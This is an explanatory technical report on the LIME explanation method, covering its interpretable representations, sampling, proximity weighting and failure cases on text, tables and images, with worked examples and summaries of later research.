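# LIME's interpretable representation, and representations computed from the model being explained

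## How LIME explains a prediction through a simplified input

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several categories, usually by giving each category a probability. Spam filters and networks that label photographs are both classifiers. A training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match a large set of labelled examples, so nobody writes its rules by hand. The trained classifier can be very accurate even though nobody can say why it gave a particular input a particular label. In a neural network, the input passes through a series of hidden layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. Anyone who has the network can print its activations, but a doctor or a loan officer couldn't use thousands of them as an explanation.

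Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, or LIME, explains one prediction at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* with the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation is a short list of the patient's symptoms with a weight on each. "Sneeze" and "headache" count towards flu, "no fatigue" counts against it, and the doctor can judge whether those are sensible reasons. To get these weights, LIME makes many copies of the input with some parts missing, records the classifier's output for each copy, and fits a simple model to the results. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers citing LIME by January 2025.

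LIME explains a prediction in terms of parts of the input, so the explanation depends on what those parts are. They are words for text and patches of similar pixels for images, and LIME chooses them without using the classifier. Some later methods choose the parts using the classifier's predictions, its activations, or features learned from its hidden layers.

### The definitions

The classifier receives an input $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$. For a photograph, $x$ contains three colour values per pixel. For text, it may be a set of word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that stand for words and that no reader can understand directly. LIME therefore works with a second version of the input, the interpretable representation $x' \in \{0,1\}^{d'}$. It has one entry for each part of the input, equal to 1 if the part is present and 0 if absent. Ribeiro and colleagues require that people be able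 to understand this representation "regardless of the actual features used by the model".

The classifier is a function $f: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}$, where $f(x)$ is the probability of one chosen class. (With several classes, LIME explains each separately.) The explanation is another function $g$, the surrogate, which takes a vector of zeros and ones and tries to reproduce the classifier's output. It comes from a family $G$ of models simple enough to show to somebody, such as linear models or decision trees. Two more ingredients complete the definition. A proximity weight $\pi_x(z)$ measures how close an altered input $z$ is to the original $x$, and a complexity measure $\Omega(g)$ grows as the surrogate gets harder to read. LIME's explanation is

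$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \bigl[\,\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)\,\bigr].$$

The term $\mathcal{L}$ is infidelity, the surrogate's error in imitating $f$ near $x$. For the linear surrogates that Ribeiro and colleagues actually use, it is a weighted sum of squared errors over a set $\mathcal{Z}$ of altered inputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_x(z_i)\,\bigl[g(z'_i) - f(z_i)\bigr]^2.$$

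Here $N$ is the number of altered inputs in $\mathcal{Z}$, $z'_i$ is the $i$-th altered input as a vector of zeros and ones, and $z_i$ is the same input in the classifier's own format. This version sets a hard limit on complexity, so $\Omega(g)$ is zero if the linear model uses at most $K$ parts and infinite otherwise. If a reader can take in six words, setting $K = 6$ gives the best available explanation that uses at most six words.

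The word "local" refers to $\pi_x$. A classifier may be too complicated for a short formula to imitate everywhere, but a short formula may still imitate it well on inputs similar to the one being explained. "Model-agnostic" means the method needs only the classifier's outputs on chosen inputs, so the same code can explain a random forest or a neural network.

### The algorithm

**Encoding** turns $x$ into $x'$. For text, LIME lists the distinct words. For an image, a segmentation algorithm (quickshift by default in the software) forms superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. For a table of numbers, LIME cuts each column into ranges, and an entry of $x'$ is 1 when the value lies in the same range as in the case being explained. The input being explained always has the encoding $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$, because all of its parts are present.

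**Sampling** produces the masks $z'$. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the text version does this. For a document with $d'$ distinct words, it draws a random number $s$ between 1 and $d'$, then picks $s$ of those words at random and deletes every occurrence of each. The default is 5,000 samples. LIME samples because $d'$ parts allow $2^{d'}$ masks, which is more than a billion for thirty words. Image users often take fewer samples. For example, *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026), a lung-cancer study, used 1,000 masks per scan with default superpixels.

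**Decoding** turns each mask back into something the classifier can process. Knab and colleagues write this step as a function $z = h(x, z')$, which takes both the original input $x$ and the mask $z'$. Rebuilding a sentence, for example, requires the original words and their order. For text, LIME deletes the words that the mask marks as absent. Most image classifiers cannot accept an image with missing pixels, so LIME fills the missing superpixels with grey or with the patch's average colour. Table columns are harder to decode because "outside this range" does not specify a number, so the software has to draw a value at random. Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, trace some of LIME's run-to-run variation on tables to this random draw.

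**Querying** means running $f$ on each decoded input and recording the output. It is the only step that uses the classifier, and it takes most of the computing time. On a laptop in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 samples, and around ten minutes for one from Google's Inception image network.

**Weighting** makes mild alterations count for more than drastic ones. In the text software the weight depends only on the fraction of distinct words deleted. With $s$ of $d'$ words gone it is

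$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d'}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where the bandwidth $\nu$ sets how quickly the weight falls off and is 0.25 by default. As $\nu$ grows, all the weights approach 1.

In the last step, LIME picks $K$ parts with the Lasso, a form of regression that drives most coefficients to exactly zero, and then fits a linear model to those parts by least squares. In the 2016 paper, this surrogate is $g(z') = w_g \cdot z'$, with no constant term. The software includes a constant and uses ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the penalty hardly matters with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words.

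The user sees the largest coefficients. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* (2016), an introductory article, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin apply these steps to a photograph that Inception labels "tree frog", with "pool table" as the next most likely label. The superpixels with the highest weights for "tree frog" cover the frog's face. For "pool table", the article points to the frog's eyes and hands, which it says look a bit like billiard balls against a green background. That comparison is a person's interpretation of the highlighted patches. LIME shows only which patches matter, so the viewer has to guess which features of them affected the network's prediction.

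### A worked example

Suppose a classifier outputs the probability that a review is positive, and the review is "not bad film". The word "film" always stays in the text, so the interpretable representation has two entries, one for "not" and one for "bad", and only four texts are possible. The numbers below are invented.

| Text | "not" | "bad" | Classifier $f$ | Linear surrogate $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
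| not bad film | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| bad film | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| not film | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If we give all four texts equal weight and fit a linear model with a constant, the weight on "not" is the average output with the word minus the average without it: $(0.8 + 0.4)/2 - (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3$. For "bad", the same calculation gives $(0.8 + 0.1)/2 - (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0$. The constant is 0.3. According to the explanation, then, "not" raises the output and "bad" makes no difference.

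But "bad" has a large effect on the output. It raises the output by 0.4 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is absent, so the two effects cancel in the average. The surrogate is off by 0.2 on each of the four outputs, for a total squared error of 0.16. The outputs' squared deviations from their own mean total 0.25, so R-squared, the share of variation that the surrogate reproduces, is $1 - 0.16/0.25 = 0.36$.

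Equal weights are the limit of a very large bandwidth. For a three-word text, the default bandwidth gives weight 1 to the intact version, about 0.76 to a version with one word removed and about 0.24 to a version with two removed. Refitting the same four points with those weights gives coefficients of roughly 0.46 for "not" and 0.16 for "bad", with a weighted R-squared of about 0.62. "Bad" has gone from irrelevant to mildly favourable, although the classifier is unchanged. Mardaoui and Garreau saw a worse case in a real explanation, where the coefficient of "came" changed from negative at a bandwidth near 0.1 to positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

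*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a companion paper, uses LIME to explain why an LSTM, a neural network that reads text in sequence, classifies "This is not bad." as positive. LIME gives positive weight to both "not" and "bad", although only the two together produce the prediction. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) acknowledges that this can mislead, because a reader who sees a positive weight on "not" may wrongly expect the word to contribute to a positive prediction in the next sentence too.

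A richer surrogate can repair the fit. The formula $g = 0.5 - 0.1\,z'_{\text{not}} - 0.4\,z'_{\text{bad}} + 0.8\,z'_{\text{not}}z'_{\text{bad}}$ matches all four outputs exactly, and its last term shows that the two words raise the output only in combination. But it needs four coefficients to describe four numbers, and a review with forty distinct words would have 780 possible pairs. Nevertheless, according to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), research on improving LIME has concentrated on the choice of the surrogate $g$.

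The other repair keeps the surrogate linear and changes the parts. It treats "not bad" as one part, which stays or goes as a whole. This leaves only two texts, with outputs 0.8 and 0.5, and the surrogate $g = 0.5 + 0.3z'$ fits both perfectly, so R-squared rises from 0.36 to 1. A badly chosen pair of words would fit just as well, because a straight line can pass through any two points. The fit is exact because "bad film" and "not film" are no longer in the data, and without them the surrogate can't show what each word does alone.

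A fairer comparison keeps all four texts. If the single entry equals 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, the refitted surrogate outputs 0.8 for the full text and 0.33 for each of the other three, with an R-squared of 0.65. The merged part is therefore the better description of this classifier, though not a perfect one, and it uses one fewer coefficient.

### How far to trust the fit

A fidelity figure applies only to the inputs on which it was measured, and the example shows how much that matters. In practice, researchers report the surrogate's error on the same altered inputs used to fit it. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, averages the local R-squared over all test cases. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses root-mean-square error and reports significantly lower error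 for its own surrogate than for LIME on every dataset and classifier tested. Both are reasonable measures of how well $g$ imitates $f$ given the parts, but neither can detect a poor choice of parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) more generally treats an explanation as a surrogate for answering a chosen collection of questions about a system, and scores its answers with a discrepancy measure. In these terms, LIME's questions all have the form "what does $f$ output when these parts are missing?"

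There is decent evidence that LIME works well for such questions when the parts suit the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that could use at most ten words for any review, so they knew in advance which words were truly important. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those words on both review datasets. Mardaoui and Garreau prove a compatible result. If the classifier only checks whether one word is present, then with enough samples LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0. If the classifier is linear in normalised word frequencies, each coefficient is about 1.36 times the word's true contribution.

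In all of these cases, though, the classifier's output depended only on which words occur, so the explanation used the same features as the classifier. The tests provide little evidence about networks that use phrases, textures, or internal features that have no name, where the choice of representation starts to matter.

### What the objective leaves open

LIME's objective minimises only over $g$. The published algorithm takes the interpretable version $x'$ as an input, which the user supplies before sampling begins, and the formula doesn't restrict how $x'$ is produced. An image segmentation based on the classifier's own activations would satisfy the definition as well as one based on colour, provided people could still understand the resulting patches. The phrase "regardless of the actual features used by the model" means that the representation must be understandable whatever features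 the model uses. It allows the representation to ignore the classifier but doesn't require it to. The LIME paper clearly treats that freedom as an advantage, since it lets LIME explain a network built on word embeddings in terms of plain words.

Sokol and colleagues make the separation explicit by dividing surrogate explainers into three interchangeable modules, for representation, sampling and explanation. Most later variants don't change the representation. In Knab and colleagues' table, 18 of 48 methods change how the parts are formed, and many of those still form them without using $f$.

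Since LIME can estimate a surrogate's fidelity on $\mathcal{Z}$, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest in the 2016 paper that the estimate could be used to choose among classes of surrogate, such as linear models and trees, but they leave the idea for future work. Choosing the representation with the best fit in the same way would be unreliable, as the "not bad" example shows, because merging parts removes inputs from $\mathcal{Z}$. In the extreme case, a single part that covers the whole document always fits perfectly and explains nothing. A rule for choosing representations would need a common set of test inputs or a penalty for coarse parts. LIME's $\Omega$ provides neither because it counts only the complexity of $g$. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, argue that the representation defines the question that an explanation answers. If they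 are right, two representations with different fidelity scores may not be competing answers to the same question.

This report distinguishes, for convenience, four degrees to which a representation can depend on the classifier. (The survey by Knab and colleagues instead sorts methods by the step they change and the problem they address.) In the first, the representation does not depend on the classifier at all. Words, superpixels and ranges cut at fixed percentiles would be the same for any classifier, so they may miss what a given classifier responds to. In the second, the representation depends on predictions obtained by queries, as when an algorithm moves the boundaries of a number range until the classifier treats all cases inside it alike. This needs only outputs, so a model-agnostic method can have a model-dependent representation. In the third, an algorithm uses a network's activations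 to group parts of the input, for instance by joining pixels to which a hidden layer responds similarly. The entries of $x'$ still stand for visible pieces of the image, and decoding can still hide them. In the fourth, features of the hidden layers themselves become the entries of $x'$. Such an entry might stand for "stripes" or for "the text is in French". It has no patch or word to delete, so switching it off means changing the activations and running the rest of the network from there.

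## What fixed words, image regions and number ranges can and cannot show

LIME chooses its words, superpixels and number ranges without using the classifier, so it explains two classifiers using the same patches of a photograph even if they judge it in entirely different ways. How much this matters depends on what the parts leave out and on what happens to the input when LIME removes one.

### Words

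LIME's list of distinct words is called a "bag of words" because it ignores where and how often each word occurs. In a review that reads "good cast, but good luck staying awake", both uses of "good" form a single part, so every mask keeps or removes both. Masks also never swap words, so an explanation can't show that their order mattered. Sokol and Flach point out that groups of neighbouring words would capture some of this, and that merging words with a common stem may make the parts easier to read. But somebody has to pick the groups without knowing which ones the classifier responds to.

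Text has a big advantage because LIME can actually remove a word. Text classifiers accept inputs of varying length, so the gap needs no filler. Deletion can still have side effects. Many text classifiers receive a document as a list of TF-IDF scores, which are high for words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. The version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse rescales these scores so that they form a vector of fixed length, so deleting some words raises the scores of all the others. They estimate that a remaining word's score rises by about 22 per cent on average when no single word dominates the document.

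A more serious limit is that LIME only deletes words from a text and never adds any. Suppose a spam filter lets a message through because the word "unsubscribe" does not occur in it. LIME's explanation of that message cannot include "unsubscribe", because the word has no entry in $x'$.

LIME's explanations are mostly sensible for classifiers that do respond to the words present. Mardaoui and Garreau tested a rule that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". On a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave large coefficients to those three words and almost nothing to the rest, and 100 repeated runs agreed closely with their theory. "Food", which is enough by itself to make the rule output 1, got more weight than the other two. But the reader sees only three positive numbers and could not tell this rule from a classifier that adds up points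 for each word.

### Number ranges

The procedure for tables is more roundabout, and Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe it in *Explaining the Explainer*. LIME cuts each column at the quartiles of the training data, giving four ranges that each hold a quarter of the training rows. To make an altered row, it picks one range at random for every column and then draws a number inside that range from a truncated bell curve. The column's entry in $z'$ is 1 if the chosen range contains the explained case's value and 0 otherwise.

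LIME loses information about numeric columns in two steps, as Sokol and Flach explain. It first replaces each number with its range, so ages 41 and 54 become identical if they fall in the same quarter. It then replaces the range with "same" or "other", depending on whether it matches the range of the instance being explained. This merges the remaining three quarters, even if the classifier treats them very differently. With two columns, sixteen combinations of ranges are reduced to four binary codes.

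A made-up loan classifier shows the damage. The applicant is 45, and the average approval probability in each age range is as follows.

| Age range | Average output | Entry in $z'$ |
|---|---|---|
| under 30 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 30 to 39 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 40 to 55 (the applicant's) | 0.6 | 1 |
| over 55 | 1.0 | 0 |

With equal weights and equally many samples per range, the output averages 0.6 across the three "other" ranges, the same as in the applicant's own range. The coefficient for age is therefore zero, even though the output rises fivefold from the youngest range to the oldest. If the sampler draws twice as many rows from the over-55 range, the "other" average rises to 0.7 and the coefficient becomes −0.1. Sokol and Flach derive this dependence algebraically for surrogates fitted by least squares. They warn that someone could manipulate an explanation by choosing a valid but convenient set of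 ranges and samples.

The same merging makes decoding random, because an entry of 0 leaves three candidate ranges. A single vector $z'$ may decode to a 22-year-old on one run and a 70-year-old on the next. Texts and images don't have this problem, since the original input and a mask determine exactly one altered input once the fill colour is fixed. Sokol and Flach avoid decoding by drawing complete rows of numbers, querying the classifier, and encoding the rows afterwards. The sampler then needs an explicit rule for staying close to the explained case, and the encoding still discards information.

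LIME's proximity weights, which give similar cases more influence, can make the explanation worse. Garreau and von Luxburg show this with the function $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, which takes ten columns but uses only two. At a bandwidth of 1, LIME gave those two columns coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, and gave the eight irrelevant columns zero. It found the right columns but gave one nearly three times the weight of the other, although the function depends on both equally strongly. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the second coefficient became zero.

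The reason is again a cancellation. The weighted samples cluster around a centre, which moves as the bandwidth changes. If the centre lands on the midpoint of the case's own range, the average of $x_2$ is the same inside and outside the range, so a linear effect of $x_2$ disappears from the comparison. The proof assumes a linear function and measures proximity on the raw numbers, whereas the default software compares binary vectors, so the exact bandwidth doesn't apply to the software. The loan example, however, goes wrong even without proximity weights. Ranges fitted to the classifier's predictions would put the cuts in better places, but a "same or other" entry would still merge everything outside the case's own range.

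### Image regions and how LIME hides them

Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation algorithm, treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position. It links every pixel to a nearby one in a denser part of this space, and pixels whose links lead to the same density peak form a superpixel. LIME then randomly keeps each superpixel or paints it over, with equal probability. By default, it paints with the superpixel's own mean colour.

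Painting an image segment in its mean colour may not remove much information. Sokol and Flach describe a photograph that a network labels "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83 per cent. When they painted all but one of the segments in their mean colours, the probability was still 77 per cent. When they painted the same segments black, it fell to 9 per cent. The mean-coloured segments evidently form a coarse copy of the picture, which keeps the outlines of objects wherever segment boundaries follow them. A segment that already has a uniform colour, such as a blurred background, barely changes when LIME "removes" it. If removing segments hardly changes the output, the surrogate has little variation to divide among them.

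To see how general this is, Sokol and Flach tested the Inception v3 network on 100 random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They cut each photograph into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 segments with SLIC, an algorithm that clusters similar pixels. They then painted over progressively more segments, from none to all, with 20 random patterns of hidden segments at each step. They repeated this with six fixed colours (black, white, red, green, blue and pink), with a random colour per segment, and with the mean colour. They measured the mean squared difference between the original probability of the top class and its probability after painting.

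Replacing segments with their mean colour changed the output less than any alternative did, and the gap widened as the segments got smaller, because small segments tend to be nearly uniform already. Fixed and random colours all gave similar results at every segment size. Sokol and Flach conclude that mean colour should be avoided. That seems right, but a bigger change in the output doesn't necessarily mean that the segment's content was removed more effectively. A photograph covered in black polygons resembles little in the training data, so some of the drop from 83 to 9 per cent may be a response to the polygons rather than to the missing dog, and the squared difference can't separate the two effects.

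Explanations based on masked inputs are supposed to describe how the classifier treats the original photograph, but nearly all their evidence comes from images that no camera would produce. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, looked for a way to fill the masked regions that avoids this problem. They started by applying eight simple colour rules, including black, the mean of the whole image and the mean of the neighbouring patches, to a photograph of a band-aid. LIME did not rank the band-aid's patch first under any of them. A replacement colour similar to the object's leaves it visible, and a contrasting one can leave a patch in the shape of a band-aid.

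Their alternative is inpainting, in which a second neural network fills each hole with plausible scenery. To measure how natural the results look, they calculated the distance between the distributions of activations that 10,000 real photographs and 50,000 altered ones produce in a late layer of Inception v3. A distance of zero means the distributions match. Filling the holes with the mean colour scored 30.5, and inpainting with a recent network called LaMa scored 6.7. An older inpainting network scored 56.5, so by this measure a generated fill can be considerably worse than a flat colour.

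Even a good inpainter can restore what the mask was meant to remove. In one photograph, LaMa used slivers of colour at the edge of the mask to paint three rose hips back in, and Lindl and colleagues had to widen the masks by a few pixels to prevent this. Inpainting also improved the explanations less than it improved the images. They scored explanations by cropping each photograph to the highlighted region, with lower (better) scores for small crops that the network still classified confidently. Over 100 photographs, the best inpainting version averaged −1.82 against −1.63 for LIME, while scores for the middle half of the photographs spread over more than a full point. Rankings of the patches agreed slightly less from run to run (0.85 against 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), and an explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4. Part of the instability probably comes from the fill, since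 what LaMa paints in one patch depends on which other patches are hidden.

### What the weights approach with unlimited samples

It would be useful to know which of these troubles are bad luck in sampling and which would remain if LIME could query the classifier for ever. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, prove that as the number of samples grows, the coefficients settle on a fixed vector. It depends only on the classifier, the image with its patches and fill, and LIME's settings. The guarantee is weak in practice, because the number of samples it calls for includes a factor of $e^{4/\nu^2}$, which exceeds $10^{27}$ at the default bandwidth of 0.25. But the limit itself is informative. When the bandwidth is large, the coefficient of superpixel $j$ approaches

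$$\beta_j = 2\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(z) \mid z'_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(z)]\bigr) = \mathbb{E}[f(z) \mid z'_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(z) \mid z'_j = 0].$$

The second form follows because each patch is present in half of the samples. This form is the average output with the patch minus the average output without it. The same calculation gave "bad" a weight of zero in the film review.

Garreau and Mardaoui then apply their theory to a classifier simple enough to check. It looks for one fixed shape and outputs 1 if every pixel of the shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape is present and lies within a single superpixel, and LIME hides patches by painting them black. That superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0, exactly as one would want. Now suppose the shape crosses $p$ superpixels. With a given one of them hidden, the output is always 0. With it visible, the output is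 1 only if the other $p - 1$ are visible too, which happens with probability $1/2^{p-1}$. So each of the $p$ patches gets a coefficient of about

$$\frac{1}{2^{p-1}}.$$

Two patches get 0.5 each and four get 0.125 each, so the total falls from 1 to 0.5. Tests on handwritten digits with 1,000 samples matched the prediction.

The amount of the shape in each patch makes no difference, so if a few stray pixels lie across a boundary, the main patch loses half its weight even though the classifier hasn't changed. A feature that the segmentation cuts into five pieces can easily rank below a less important one that it leaves whole. Taking more samples would only make that ranking more stable.

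For a linear classifier $f(x) = \sum_u \lambda_u x_u$, where $u$ runs over the pixels, they obtain an exact formula at any bandwidth:

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - \bar{x}_u).$$

Here $J_j$ is the set of pixels in superpixel $j$, and $\bar{x}$ is the image with every patch painted over. If each patch is painted with its mean colour and $\lambda_u$ is the same throughout a patch, the pixels' deviations from that mean add up to zero, so the coefficient is zero however strongly the classifier responds to the patch's brightness.

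The formula also connects LIME to integrated gradients. That method scores each pixel by multiplying its difference from a reference image by the classifier's average sensitivity to that pixel along the straight path between the two images. For a linear classifier, LIME's coefficient for a superpixel equals the sum of these scores over its pixels. Garreau and Mardaoui measured how closely the two methods agree for deep networks, which are not linear. For 1,000 images per network, they took the five top-ranked superpixels under each method and divided the size of the overlap by the size of the combined set.

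| Network | Images | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 (small images) | 0.99 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet challenge | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet challenge | 0.42 |
| Inception v3 | ImageNet challenge | 0.35 |

Choosing at random among 60 superpixels, the average number for the larger images, would give an overlap of about 0.05. An overlap of 0.35 means that the two methods share two or three of their top five patches, so "near-equality" is fair for simple networks but too strong for Inception. The connection does not hold at all for classifiers built from decision trees, because their outputs change in jumps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

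Where the match holds, LIME's explanation is roughly a map of pixel scores summed within superpixels that quickshift computed beforehand. The superpixel boundaries determine which scores are summed together, and positive and negative scores in the same superpixel offset each other.

### The same classifier under different segmentations

If boundaries matter this much, changing only the boundaries should change the explanation. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, using scanned pages, where patches of similar colour have little to do with the layout. They trained a ResNet-50 network on RVL-CDIP, which contains 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confuses. They ran LIME with a linear surrogate and black fill throughout, using 100 to 8,000 masks.

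Besides quickshift and SLIC, they tried dividing the page using a regular grid or boxes that a text-recognition program placed around each piece of text. Some versions combined the boxes with a grid over the remaining background. In the table below, "agreement" is the rank correlation between repeated runs. "Insertion" starts from a blacked-out page and restores the regions in order of importance, so a high score is good. "Deletion" blacks them out in the same order, so a low score is good.

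| Parts | Agreement | R-squared | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
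| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes did best on both insertion and deletion, and their explanations were far more stable than those over quickshift patches. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that parts should follow the structure of the document, which is a somewhat broader claim than the figures support. A plain 4 × 4 grid, which ignores the text, gave the most stable explanations, and the finest combination of boxes and grid was less stable than SLIC. Much of the stability therefore seems to come from having few parts, which leaves fewer coefficients to estimate. The R-squared values are also hard to compare, since each segmentation was scored on its own masks.

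The strangest result comes from keeping the same text boxes and adding the rest of the image as a single background region, which lowers the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179. Perhaps blacking out the whole background changes the image so much that it outweighs the effect of the text. Whatever the cause, the scores clearly depend on the complete list of parts, not just on whether it includes the right ones.

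A known flaw in the data provides more convincing evidence. Many RVL-CDIP pages carry identification codes that give away their category, and earlier research cited by Telnoff and colleagues found that networks lose considerable accuracy when the codes are covered. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages by hand. On 15 of them, the code was the most important region in the explanation over text boxes. In the explanation over SLIC segments, the code ranked in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. An analyst who looks at only the five or ten highest-ranked segments, as most would, would probably miss the code on those 10 pages.

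Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to SLIC merging the small code with the background around it. Splitting the code between several segments would also weaken it, by Garreau and Mardaoui's halving rule. The comparison somewhat favours the boxes, because it covers only pages where they had already found the code and leaves out any where only SLIC succeeded. Still, a real network had learned this shortcut, and whether LIME exposed it depended on a preprocessing step. The text boxes worked because somebody knew that text matters on a page. For photographs, a segmentation network could similarly supply whole objects.

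### A reason that no patch contains

No choice of region boundaries helps when a prediction depends on something other than a region. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge in the original LIME paper that some interpretable representations "will not be powerful enough to explain certain behaviors". Their example is a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The presence or absence of superpixels cannot express the sepia tone, because it covers the whole photograph.

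Better samplers have fixed many other problems with LIME, but this is not just a sampling problem. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traces much of LIME's instability on images to its proximity weights. In the paper's formulation, hiding just one superpixel cuts a sample's weight to $e^{-16}$, about one ten-millionth, so the penalty on large coefficients overwhelms the data. That formulation computes the weight from the number of hidden patches; with the cosine distance described earlier, the weights fall much more gently. The GLIME method instead draws more samples near the original and gives all samples equal weight.

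On 100 ImageNet photographs, GLIME produced stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples, while LIME's top 20 patches overlapped by only about 0.4 between runs even with more than 2,000. One version of GLIME adds random noise instead of painting patches over, which removes the dependence on a fill colour. Ten participants rated GLIME's explanations more helpful for understanding the network's mistakes, giving them 3.42 out of 5, compared with 2.33 for LIME's. These are substantial improvements, but Tan and colleagues still use quickshift's superpixels in all these experiments, and the result is still one number per patch, however the samples are generated.

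The sepia case shows why that can't be enough. Suppose the "retro" score is the average brownness of all the pixels, which is a linear classifier with the same $\lambda_u$ everywhere. Painting a patch in its mean colour leaves the average unchanged, so all $2^{d'}$ masks produce the same output. A constant surrogate then reproduces the classifier without error, so the explanation is perfect by LIME's own measure even though every coefficient is zero.

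The same problem remains with grey fill. Each patch now gets a positive weight equal to the brownness it contributes, and a linear surrogate over all the patches is again exact. A viewer who sees the largest brown patches highlighted, say a coat and a wooden door, would reasonably conclude that the classifier responds to coats and doors. Querying every mask wouldn't correct that impression, because the surrogate already fits them all. The representation lacks an entry for "sepia", whose decoder would have to recolour the entire photograph while leaving the coat and door in place. To add that entry, somebody has to suspect the tint in advance or find it by examining the classifier.

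## Number ranges and rules fitted to the classifier's predictions

LIME queries a classifier to find out what it responds to, but only after choosing its parts. An explainer can instead query first and use the outputs to decide where the parts begin and end. This works well for tables of numbers, because a range is a pair of thresholds that an algorithm can move without looking inside the classifier.

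Sokol and Flach call quartiles a "distribution-aware" discretisation because the cuts depend only on where the data lie. A "class-aware" discretisation also uses the classifier's predictions and puts the cuts where those predictions change. They prefer the class-aware kind for local explanations because the surrogate is meant to approximate the classifier near one case.

### A threshold at 6.2

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when $x$ is at least 6.2 and 0 otherwise. Values of $x$ are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the case to explain has $x = 6.5$. A fixed discretisation puts this case in the range 5 to 7. Inside that range, the classifier outputs 1 from 6.2 to 7, a share of $0.8/2 = 0.4$. Outside it, the classifier outputs 1 from 7 to 10, a share of $3/8 = 0.375$. With equal weights, the surrogate's coefficient is the difference, 0.025. A reader would conclude that $x$ hardly matters,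 although $x$ alone decides the prediction.

Narrower fixed ranges help only up to a point. The range 6 to 7 gives a coefficient of 0.47, and 6.5 to 6.6 gives 0.63. It can't get much higher, because "outside the range" still includes most of the values for which the output is 1. A single cut at 6.2 solves the problem. The output is always 1 above the cut and always 0 below it, so the coefficient is 1 and the surrogate makes no errors. (The entry is now identical to the prediction, which can cause trouble of its own.)

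### How a decision tree places the cuts

A decision tree divides data by comparing one column at a time with a threshold, and the groups at the end are its leaves. To choose thresholds, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed each group is. For a group $H$ of rows, Sokol and Flach use the Gini impurity,

$$\mathcal{L}_G(H) = \sum_{c} p_H(c)\,\bigl(1 - p_H(c)\bigr),$$

where $p_H(c)$ is the share of rows in $H$ with label $c$. When the aim is to explain a classifier, the labels are its predictions. The impurity is zero if all rows in the group have the same label. If the classifier outputs probabilities, the mean squared distance from the group's average takes the place of the Gini formula. The score for a whole set of ranges is the average over groups, weighted by size:

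$$Q = \frac{\sum_i |H_i|\,\mathcal{L}(H_i)}{\sum_i |H_i|}.$$

In the example, 38 per cent of all values produce a 1, so the impurity before any cut is $2 \times 0.38 \times 0.62 = 0.47$. A cut at 5 lowers it to 0.18, a cut at 7 to 0.14, and a cut at 6.2 to zero. The algorithm tries the available thresholds in every column, keeps the one that lowers impurity most, and repeats the search on each side of the cut. It has only a finite sample, so it can't locate the boundary exactly. If the nearest samples lie at 5.9 and 6.4, every cut between them gives zero impurity, and a typical implementation picks the midpoint, 6.15.

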